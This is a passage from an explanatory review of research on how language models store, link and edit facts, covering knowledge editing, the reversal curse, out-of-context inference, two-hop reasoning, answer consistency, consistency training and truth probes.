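*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) complicates this account. It found that many facts don't produce the expected pattern in causal tracing. It also tested ROME's edits on more than paraphrases, and in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B they succeeded much less often when the test reversed the statement or replaced a word with a synonym. After an edit, GPT-2 XL would output Rome as the capital of Canada, but the change was mostly tied to particular words. Such an edit changes how the model completes a sentence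 without necessarily changing other facts that depend on the edited one.

A model may also store a single fact in more than one place. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* fine-tuned models on invented countries, capitals and animals, then returned the weights to their original values one layer at a time. For models trained on plain statements, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third. The models had apparently stored each fact in two places, and only the version in the lower layers was useful for reasoning.

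Neither account requires a model to link related facts. Suppose a model stores Velling's birth year under a key that responds to "born in", and her age at the end of 2008 under a key that responds to questions about her age. An update that changes the first value from 1961 to 1956 can leave the second at 47. The two values would then contradict each other, but this would not raise the model's training loss unless a document involved both.

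### The reversal curse

Reversed statements are a simple test of whether a model links two forms of a fact. "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" implies that the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that models trained on one of these statements fail to learn the other.

The researchers invented pairs of names and descriptions and divided the pairs into three groups of 30. The name always came before the description in the first group and after it in the second. The third group had both orders in separate documents, so that the models could learn that facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three groups, then tested it on new wordings of the facts from the first two. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion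 weights, answered exactly right.

| Order in training | Test in the same order | Test in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The lower figure for descriptions is partly due to scoring, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

A model might store the reversed fact too weakly to output it, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities of names. When they prompted the model with a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. In one run, the average log probabilities were −10.47 for correct names and −10.28 for random ones. Training on a document that logically implied the reversed fact, the strongest support a separate document can give, therefore had no measurable effect in this test.

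The failure also appeared in smaller versions of GPT-3 and in Llama models, and it persisted when the researchers enlarged the dataset to 40,000 examples. Allen-Zhu and Li found it in models trained from scratch, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it. Models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

The effect is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Web pages probably mention Tom Cruise before his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, more often than the reverse, so the model has probably seen less text in the order the second question requires. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of frequency from a failure to reverse facts, whereas the test with invented names can.

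### Why a key for A gives no key for B

The key-value account suggests an explanation. Suppose a weight matrix stores only the fact that A is B, using a key k(A) of length 1 and a value v(B):

W = v(B) k(A)ᵀ

W k(A) = v(B)

W k(B) = [k(A) · k(B)] v(B)

A prompt about A retrieves B, but a prompt about B retrieves only a multiple of B's own value, usually a small one, and never A. The matrix does contain A's key, but reading it out would require multiplying by the matrix's transpose, which the network never does. To answer the reverse question, the model needs a second entry, v(A) k(B)ᵀ.

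Training on "A is B" does little to make the model create an entry for recalling A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may alter the representation of A to include information about B. But the size and direction of the update depend on how well the model predicted B after A, not on whether it will later have to predict A after B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same basic explanation, and contrasts left-to-right models with models that learn to fill in hidden words.

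*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers a related explanation, that models represent the same entity inconsistently and entangle its representations with those of other entities. If a model represents "Daphne Barrington" one way when the name appears in a prompt and another way when it is about to write the name, what it learns about her through one representation need not affect the other.

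Repetition in ordinary text can partly hide the problem, because it can help a model retrieve a fact in both directions. A biography might mention Velling, then her bridge, then Velling again, which trains the model to predict her name after the bridge. *RECALL* (2025) calls such patterns self-referencing causal cycles and finds that they arise from repeated passages in pretraining text.

### Two remedies, and what they do inside the model

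The most direct remedy is to make the model practise the missing prediction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two ways of doing so. In masked language modelling, a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The second method keeps a left-to-right model but puts a copy of each sentence with some words hidden before the complete sentence, so the model can use later words to predict earlier ones. On test facts that had appeared in only one order, accuracy in the reverse order was:

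| Test set | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with masked copies | Either method, source name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, both methods failed completely when the model never had to predict the name that the reverse question asks for. The first two columns don't compare the methods fairly, because the language tests used BERT for one and the much larger Gemma 3 4B for the other.

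Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether the successful models had linked the two directions. They compared feed-forward activations for 20 facts and found that those for "A is B" and "B is A" were far apart. They also subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, and trained a probe to distinguish these differences from differences between two separate facts. The probe often did no better than chance, so there was no recognisable step that turned a fact into its reverse. The models had apparently stored each direction separately. The probe could detect only linear links, however, so a nonlinear one could still exist.

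Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a remedy without reversed facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented married couples, using three kinds of question for each:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

Only the first gives any information about who is married to whom, and none requires the model to predict "Alice" from "Bob". Yet the model then answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly about half the time, compared with almost never after training on the husband facts alone.

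Their theory explains this through a preference for simple weights. In a one-layer transformer, gradient descent tends towards the weight matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. To illustrate the idea with a single couple, let the columns stand for the input names Alice and Bob and the rows for the output names in the same order. The unknown r is the weight from Bob to Alice:

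forward fact only: [0 r; 1 0], with nuclear norm 1 + |r|

with the identity statements: [1 r; 1 1], with nuclear norm √5 ≈ 2.24 at r = 0 and 2 at r = 1

With only the forward fact, any reverse link increases the matrix's norm. When each name must also lead to itself, adding the reverse link reduces the norm, because one pattern then covers the whole matrix. This resembles the compression argument for storing related facts through a shared rule. It is also an example of ordinary gradient descent linking facts that no document had linked.

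The effect is fragile in a real language model. Accuracy rose from 12% to 55% when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was raised from 0.15 to 0.30. It was nearly 100% when single-token numbers replaced the names, but about 10% for names three tokens long. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Replacing the second question with "The name of Alice is? Alice" removed the benefit entirely, although the two questions should be equivalent under the theory.

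### Inferring a city from scattered distances

The reversal curse concerns arbitrary pairs, such as a name and a film. Models do much better when many documents depend on one hidden fact. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about places with names such as "City 50337". One document might give its distance from Sydney and another might place it north of Kinshasa, but none identified it as Paris.

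The coded places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each, the researchers picked 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single distance would reveal the place. They added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to every distance, rounded the result, and converted about half of the distances to miles. With five wordings of each question, there were 5,045 documents per place, and the model was trained on each once.

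A distance from one city puts the unknown city on a circle. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third can rule one out. Because of the errors, each circle is a band several hundred kilometres wide, but only a small area lies within all the bands. Finding the city therefore requires the model to use the mutual consistency of many claims.

When asked which city a code stood for, the ten fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time on average. Guessing among the five cities in the set would be right 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a common local food from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one a probability of 57%. Their estimates of the distance to new cities at least 2,000 kilometres away were off by an average of 283 kilometres. GPT-4 did better on all these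 tests.

The models seem to have inferred the cities during training rather than when they answered. GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline when it was given up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of in training and answered without written reasoning. If it can't combine 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to recall hundreds from memory and combine them in one step. A simpler explanation is that each document shifted the representation of "City 50337" towards a place that fitted the distance, and only Paris fitted all the distances across thousands of documents.

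Some of the other tasks are less informative about consistency. In one, models trained on single coin flips learned whether a coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, so the models had combined many documents, but they could have done so by matching frequencies. In another task, models trained to calculate f(x) from x could also find x from f(x), which seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this worked because the functions were simple and the models could already invert them.

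Prior knowledge could also override the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby places in Turkey. The researchers therefore chose famous cities for the main experiment. A model may give a common answer that roughly fits the documents instead of a rarer one that fits them exactly.

The same ability may explain how models learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results this way, treating a source's reliability as the hidden fact that accounts for many separate documents.

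### Shared maps and shared languages

A model can place City 50337 only if it has usable knowledge of where other cities are. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations for place names and could predict latitude and longitude. Similar probes predicted dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Few documents give a place's coordinates, so the model probably built much of its geographic knowledge from scattered mentions of regions, routes and neighbouring places.

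A common map could let one document affect what a model predicts about another. If Velling's birth year, graduation year and age all depended on a single position in time, learning one of them would change the model's predictions of the others. The City 50337 experiment is better evidence than the probes that models use their representations of geography, though it doesn't show that they use the directions the probes found.

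Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a model's computation through its internal features and alters some of them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages. Features specific to each language handled the wording of the answer.

A model can share concepts across languages without sharing every fact. Liu and colleagues measured consistency between English and another language as the number of facts OLMo-7B recalled in both, divided by the number it recalled in at least one. If the model stored each fact once and could recall it in any language, the score would be close to 1. For most languages, the score stayed well below that throughout training and closely followed accuracy in the other language. When the model recalled a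 fact in the other language, it almost always recalled it in English too, but it recalled many facts only in English. It might have stored those facts in a common form and failed to retrieve them in other languages, so we can't tell from the scores how it stored them.

### Stories split across documents

Sometimes separate documents belong together but don't help to predict one another. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *EpiK-Eval*, wrote 1,800 short stories such as this one:

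- Tom went fishing on Monday.
- Tom went hiking on Wednesday.
- Tom went fishing on Saturday.

Researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same stories cut into 6,800 single-sentence documents, with titles such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3". They then asked questions such as "How many times did Tom go fishing?" A correct answer had to repeat the whole story before giving the result.

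Models trained on the separate sentences did far worse. They rarely recalled a whole story correctly and more often made up events. When they did recall one, they reasoned about it at least as well as the models trained on whole stories, so their main problem was recalling all the parts. Accuracy improved with size, but Prato and colleagues extrapolated the trend in recall and estimated that a model trained on separate sentences would need 172 billion weights to match one with 80 million weights trained on whole stories. The largest model they tested had about 3 billion, so the estimate is very uncertain.

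Their explanation is that training rewards a link between documents only if it helps to predict text. The activities and days in these stories were random, so knowing that Tom fished on Monday barely helps to predict what he did on Wednesday. In the city experiment, by contrast, a model that had worked out the city's location could predict thousands of other distances.

This difference suggests that a model will join facts during training when one helps to predict another. Velling's birth year helps to predict her age and graduation date, so her documents are more like the distances than the stories. But City 50337 had 5,045 documents, all with the same code name, while an obscure engineer might have three. Nobody seems to have measured how few documents are enough. A model might also learn the general relation between birth years and ages from text about millions of other people, and would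 then need fewer documents about each new person.

### Questions that need two facts

A model that stores two facts separately can still combine them when it answers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with 693 invented chains of facts. For example, one document says Russ is married to Hay, another says Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the test question asks where Russ's spouse was born.

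The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each fact. For 450 of the chains, the training text also included the combined question, answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. The models learned these facts well and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". When they had to answer immediately, accuracy was no better than chance, and in the two models where the researchers could measure it, the correct city was no more probable than a random one.

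One possible cause is that the facts are stored in the wrong order across layers. A model has to look up Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace, so the first fact has to be stored in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues forced this arrangement by training layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, but accuracy without written steps stayed near chance. If the order were the only problem, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly even without this intervention.

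Their preferred explanation resembles the one for the reversal curse. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal representation that leads the model to write "Hay" may not match the one it uses to retrieve facts about Hay. Once the model has written the name, it can read it as input and retrieve the birthplace.

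Llama 3 8B did score above chance without writing out intermediate steps when both facts were in the prompt, or when they had always appeared in the same training document. In the second case, the model may not look up two facts, because it can learn a direct association between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions Russ first.

A better test used pairs of facts, one newly taught and one from pretraining. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the pretraining facts. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 64% of the two-fact questions correctly. It answered roughly 20% correctly, which was well above chance. The researchers could not explain why using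 one fact from pretraining made such a difference.

The form of the training text may also matter. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* reports that the same Llama model became much better at two-step questions when trained on passages that only implied each fact. That study used just 20 pairs of facts and put five example questions in the prompt, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Balesni and colleagues. The same passages also raised accuracy on reversed questions from 52.5% to 97.5%, but that may simply be because the model had practice in predicting the country after seeing the capital, which comes first in the sample passage.

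Correct immediate answers about real people are weaker evidence, because the combined answer may have appeared in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues report that such memorisation explains much, but not all, of the success in earlier studies. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku has circuits that carry out both steps, as well as shortcuts that go straight to the answer.

Written reasoning could therefore let a model use support that isn't built into its stored facts. It might write that Velling was 47 on the last day of 2008, subtract, and answer 1961, even if training on the newspaper story hadn't made 1961 more probable as a direct answer. So a test for corroboration in the weights should require an immediate answer. Written reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model can't retrieve. If the question describes an engineer who was 47 at the end of 2008 and asks for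 her name, the model has to recall "Marta Velling" from the description, and it may not have learned to do that from a story that always put her name first.

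## Do a model's answers about related facts agree with one another?

Language models often answer a question correctly, then contradict that answer when asked the same question in different words or asked about something the answer implies. Their answers agree with one another more often about well-known facts, but it is hard to tell whether that agreement reinforces a fact in the model or only reflects how often the facts appeared in training. Extra training can make answers more consistent.

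### Four kinds of agreement

Researchers test several kinds of agreement. For Marta Velling, they would be:

- **Paraphrase:** the model gives the same year for "When was Velling born?" and "What is Velling's year of birth?"
- **Negation:** if it accepts "Velling was born in 1961", it rejects "Velling was not born in 1961".
- **Implication:** if it accepts 1961, it also accepts that she was 47 at the end of 2008.
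- **Neighbour facts:** it also answers correctly about her university, her profession and her bridge.

A model could pass the first three tests while being wrong, for example by always giving 1958 and an age of 50. The neighbour test, however, usually counts correct answers, so a model that gets Velling's university wrong fails it even though the error doesn't contradict her birth year.

### Rewording the question

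Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on". They compared a model's answers for every pair of patterns about the same kind of fact and calculated the share of pairs that matched. If a model answers four versions of a question with 1961, 1961, 1961 and 1958, three of the six pairs match, so it scores 50%.

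The larger version of BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, scored 61.1% for consistency. It was right about 48.1% of facts when tested with one standard wording, but right on every wording for only 29.5%. These scores are inflated because the model could choose only from plausible answers. A program that always gave the most common answer would score 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy.

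Newer models answer more consistently, though they were tested with different measures. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a range of models on six versions of each multiple-choice question. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70% to 85% of questions.

Stable answers are also more likely to be right. BERT's answers matched in 65.2% of pairs when at least one wording produced the correct answer, and in 48.1% when none did. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, found the same pattern in newer models by putting a neutral sentence before each question. For example, they added "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then measured how much the two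 sets differed.

Across 16 models, a correct answer to a short factual question had a higher stability score than a wrong one 82.3% of the time. Asking the same question repeatedly and measuring agreement gave 79.2%. On school statistics questions, the figure for the stability score was only 59.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Stability is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but models can also give stable answers that are wrong.

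### Negations and implications

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 yes-or-no questions and four logical rewordings of each. A model passed a set only if it answered all five versions correctly. The table shows results from April 2026.

| Model | Original question correct | All five versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
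| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some decline is inevitable when a model has to answer five questions correctly. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered every version as accurately as the original, with independent errors, it would have passed about 95% of the sets. Most of the remaining decline came from double negations and contrapositives (which turn "if A then B" into "if not B then not A"). The model answered both the original and the reworded question correctly for 98.7% of passive-voice versions, but for only 84.6% of double negations and 72.4% of contrapositives.

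Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's unchanged. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on sets with nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", because it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250.

These results provide little evidence about stored facts, because most of the questions supply their own premises. One, for example, gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining, and asks about the ground. Other questions do use general knowledge, but a model that wrongly answers "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" may just have mishandled the negations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that accuracy varied with wording, from 67.6% to 71.4% across five ways of asking an affirmative question,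 but from 29.2% to 58.4% across ways of negating it.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, tested recalled facts with simpler sentences. Llama 2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one. The newer but smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation only 42% of the time. Random answers would be opposite 50% of the time, so the model probably favoured one label regardless of the statement. When it accepted the first part of an implication, it accepted the second 54% of the time.

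### Neighbour facts and misleading context

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked whether a model holds a fact more firmly when it also knows related facts. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they placed these questions after a made-up discussion in which other AI systems all gave the same wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

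To predict which facts would survive, they defined a neighbour-consistency score. If p is the share of samples in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m neighbour questions,

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbours' accuracies. If the target's accuracy is 1.0 and three neighbours have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is

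1.0 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.36^(1/3) ≈ 0.71

A single neighbour that the model always gets wrong reduces the score to zero.

The main dataset has 2,000 questions, each with nearly eight neighbours on average. Some neighbours check an attribute of the correct answer, some check a consequence, and others ask the model to pick the answer from similar alternatives. One question asked where in Waldo County, Maine, a railway began. The model correctly answered Belfast every time, but said "No" when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County. It switched to Burnham Junction after reading a passage that cited "verified records" placing Burnham Junction in that county.

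Xu and colleagues took the facts that each model had answered correctly in every sample, and compared the 35% that had the highest neighbour scores to the 35% that had the lowest. The table shows how much accuracy fell, relative to its starting level, after one piece of misleading context.

| Model | From peers, high score | From peers, low score | From a cited source, high score | From a cited source, low score |
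|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

The gap appeared in all four models, and it showed no clear trend with size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When all six peers gave the wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 81% on high-scoring facts and 62% on low-scoring ones. Both figures are far above the 33.8% in the first experiment, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions or the prompt. A single correct peer noticeably improved accuracy on both groups of facts.

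### Do consistent neighbours make a fact firmer?

Xu and colleagues justify the score with a Bayesian argument. They suppose that a model either has a structured understanding of a fact or has memorised it in isolation. Correct answers about neighbours are very likely in the first case and unlikely in the second, so they are evidence of structured understanding. But a model that had memorised the target and every neighbour separately would also get a perfect score. Xu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a model without structured understanding can only guess at the neighbours.

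Frequent coverage could easily produce such a model, since pages about a popular subject repeat its neighbour facts along with its main ones. Xu and colleagues had another language model rate the popularity of each question from 1 to 10. The median rating was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones, which were also rated as more difficult. They don't compare facts of equal popularity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of consistent neighbours from that of frequency.

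The score may also reflect differences in how likely the model is to answer correctly about the target fact itself. A model that gives the correct answer with 98% probability has a better than even chance of being right 30 times out of 30. The high-scoring facts could therefore have started with higher probabilities than the low-scoring ones, even if the model was right all 30 times on every fact in both groups. Comparing facts with equal log probabilities and equal numbers of mentions in training would remove both problems.

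### Changing one fact and checking the others

Editing a model tests more directly whether one fact depends on another. If a model's answers about Velling's age depend on her birth year, editing the birth year in the model should also change the age it gives.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits for this purpose. In one example, the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince. Six tests then check the facts around it:

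| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
| Composition, through the new answer | Carminowe's profession is one of the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Composition, through another subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Alias | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
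| Specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged |

The researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only tests for which the model had stated the relevant facts correctly before the edit. Methods that edit the weights averaged 38% to 66% across the tests. The edited models almost always passed the alias test but did much worse on implications. After ROME edits to GPT-J, for instance, the logical generalisation score was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

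The researchers suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit. That would fit the idea that related facts reinforce one another, but facts about popular subjects are also repeated more often, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as Xu and colleagues' popularity ratings.

The models could often infer the implications of the new fact when it was in the prompt. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored an average of 29 points higher than changing the weights with ROME. The models therefore encoded how the facts were related, but changing the weights didn't use that information.

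Failed edits usually changed the model's answers about related facts. In a sample of failures after ROME edits to three models, the model gave its original answer only 20.5% to 27% of the time. Otherwise, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. This might be because related facts share weights with the edited one, or because the edit damaged everything the model associated with the subject's name.

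Newer editing methods still have these problems. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods on 100 edits about popular subjects. They scored 19% to 26% on logical generalisation and zero on composition through another subject. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on GPT-J using a different measure. On average, the edits correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also disrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

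Huang and colleagues also found that, for most editing methods, edits spread better among facts whose weights had become more entangled during pretraining. This suggests pretraining links some related facts more closely than others. The finding is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the entanglement themselves.

One remedy for inconsistent answers after an edit is to edit the implied facts too. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, but the model still gives Rose as Alice's mother. The method applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, queries the model for Carol's spouse, and gets Mary. It then edits both facts together, making Carol Alice's father and Mary her mother.

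Weight editing is an unusual way to teach a model something, so its failures might not carry over to ordinary training. *Believe It or Not* found that training on many varied documents spreads a false claim to related tasks much better than editing does. But training on the bare fact alone also fails to teach a model its consequences. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ten new facts at a time, and the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of questions about their consequences.

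### Training a model to be consistent

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Akyürek and colleagues point out that standard training makes the statements in a document more probable, but not necessarily their consequences. Their method has the model write out the consequences and then trains it on them:

1. Start with a statement, either supplied by the researchers or written by the model.
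2. Have the model write other statements that the first one implies or contradicts.
3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true on its own.
4. Find the most probable combination of true and false labels that contains no contradiction.
5. Fine-tune the model on the result.

Suppose the model gives "Velling was born in 1958" a 60% chance of being true. It gives the implied statement "She was 50 at the end of 2008" a 30% chance, and the contradictory statement "She was 47 at the end of 2008" a 70% chance. If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, which gives

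0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054

If the first is false, the other two can take their more probable labels:

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196

The procedure therefore labels 1958 false, although the model gave it a probability above one half. It explicitly uses mutual consistency to correct the model's answer.

The method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5% when it used statements the model had written itself. Without step 4, accuracy was 77.5%. The share of pairs of incompatible claims in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. In one pair, the claims were that the actor Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland.

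Not all of this improvement came from reasoning about consistency. Training only on the model's own initial statements that it rated as probable, without implications or contradictions, reduced the share to 20.4% and raised accuracy on factual claims to 80.0%. The benefit is clearer for new facts. With the best version of the method, a model that had learned ten new facts correctly answered 41.7% of questions about their consequences, compared with 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method also weakened the reversal curse, raising accuracy on reversed parent-and-child questions from 2.2% to 48.3%.

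Calanzone and colleagues instead put the logical rules into the loss. They ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, treat the answers as independent, and add up the probability of every combination that obeys the rule:

loss = −log P(the rule holds)

An implication fails only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If a model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" 0.4, the rule that flowers are mortal fails with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The loss is then −log 0.46, or about 0.78. Raising the second probability to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.09. Lowering the first to about 0.15 would cut it by the same amount, but the model would then be consistent and wrong about whether a daffodil is a flower. The researchers therefore also supply correct labels for some facts.

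The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on simple facts about animals, plants and objects. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the accuracy score combines precision and recall.

| Training | Factual accuracy | Negation | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implication rule only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
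| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Training on one kind of agreement did not reliably produce the other. After a model was trained on implications, its answers were consistent with nearly all of them, but it almost always gave a statement and its negation the same label. Training on both rules improved both kinds of agreement. But on a separate collection of facts, this combined training raised the negation score only from 0.26 to 0.42, and the score for reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

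Xu and colleagues designed structure-aware training to make new facts resistant to misleading context. They chose 100 facts that were new to Qwen2.5-32B and trained it on paraphrased questions and answers about them. They then made two copies of the model. A fixed "teacher" copy received each question alone, while a "student" copy received it after a passage about neighbour facts or some ordinary web text. They trained the student to match the teacher's answer probabilities.

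| Training | Accuracy without misleading context | Average accuracy with misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions and answers | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions and answers with supporting information | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

Xu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%, which matches the gain of roughly 30 percentage points over paraphrased questions. The student had more training than the paraphrase model, since it started from that model's weights. Its training also rewarded it for giving the same answer whatever text came first, so it may have learned to ignore surrounding text rather than to connect the new facts to their neighbours. The comparison doesn't show how much the neighbour passages contributed beyond the web text.

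### What pretraining leaves undone

The gains from these methods show that next-token prediction doesn't always make a fact's consequences as probable as the fact itself, at least in the models tested. Most of those models are small or several years old, and larger ones trained on more text may be more consistent.

The gains also suggest that models learn a good deal in pretraining about which claims are consistent. When deductive closure training used the model's own statements, Llama 2 7B received no outside facts and supplied the implications, contradictions and probabilities itself. The model could detect a conflict between two claims presented together, but it had not applied that ability to everything it had learned.

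A model can often give consistent answers about a well-known subject without inferring any of them, because the training text states each fact directly. Web pages state, for example, that Paris is the capital of France, that the French government sits there and that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Consistent answers about Velling would be more informative if her birth year appeared in training and her age did not, because the model would have to derive her age from her birth year.

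## What do probes for truth detect inside a model?

In many language models, a probe can distinguish simple true statements from false ones, and it often still works on new topics and sentence forms. But most of these tests use simple facts, where the true statement is also what most training text says and what a careful writer would say, so the results rarely show which of these the model represents. Most probes also classify statements one at a time, which reveals little about whether the model tracks how claims support one another.

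### What a truth direction could be tracking

Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a high score and "Paris is in Italy" a low one. The direction it has found might track truth. It might also track agreement with most of the training text, the probability of the sentence, or whether a certain kind of writer, such as an encyclopedia author, would say it. These readings predict different scores for misconceptions, negations and rare facts:

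| What the direction tracks | Misconception that most text repeats | True statement containing "not" | True fact that few documents mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Low | High | High, if the model has learned it |
| Agreement with most training text | High | High | High, unless a false version is more common |
| Probability of the sentence | High | Often low | Usually low |
| What a certain kind of writer would say | Depends on the writer | High | High, if that writer would know it |

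*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes what earlier probes found as consistency with most of the training examples. If most pages had copied a wrong birth year for Marta Velling, a direction that tracked this consistency would favour the wrong year. A low score for a widespread mistake would therefore be better evidence that a direction tracks truth than any number of correct scores for capital cities, about which most text is correct.

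### The first probes and the word "not"

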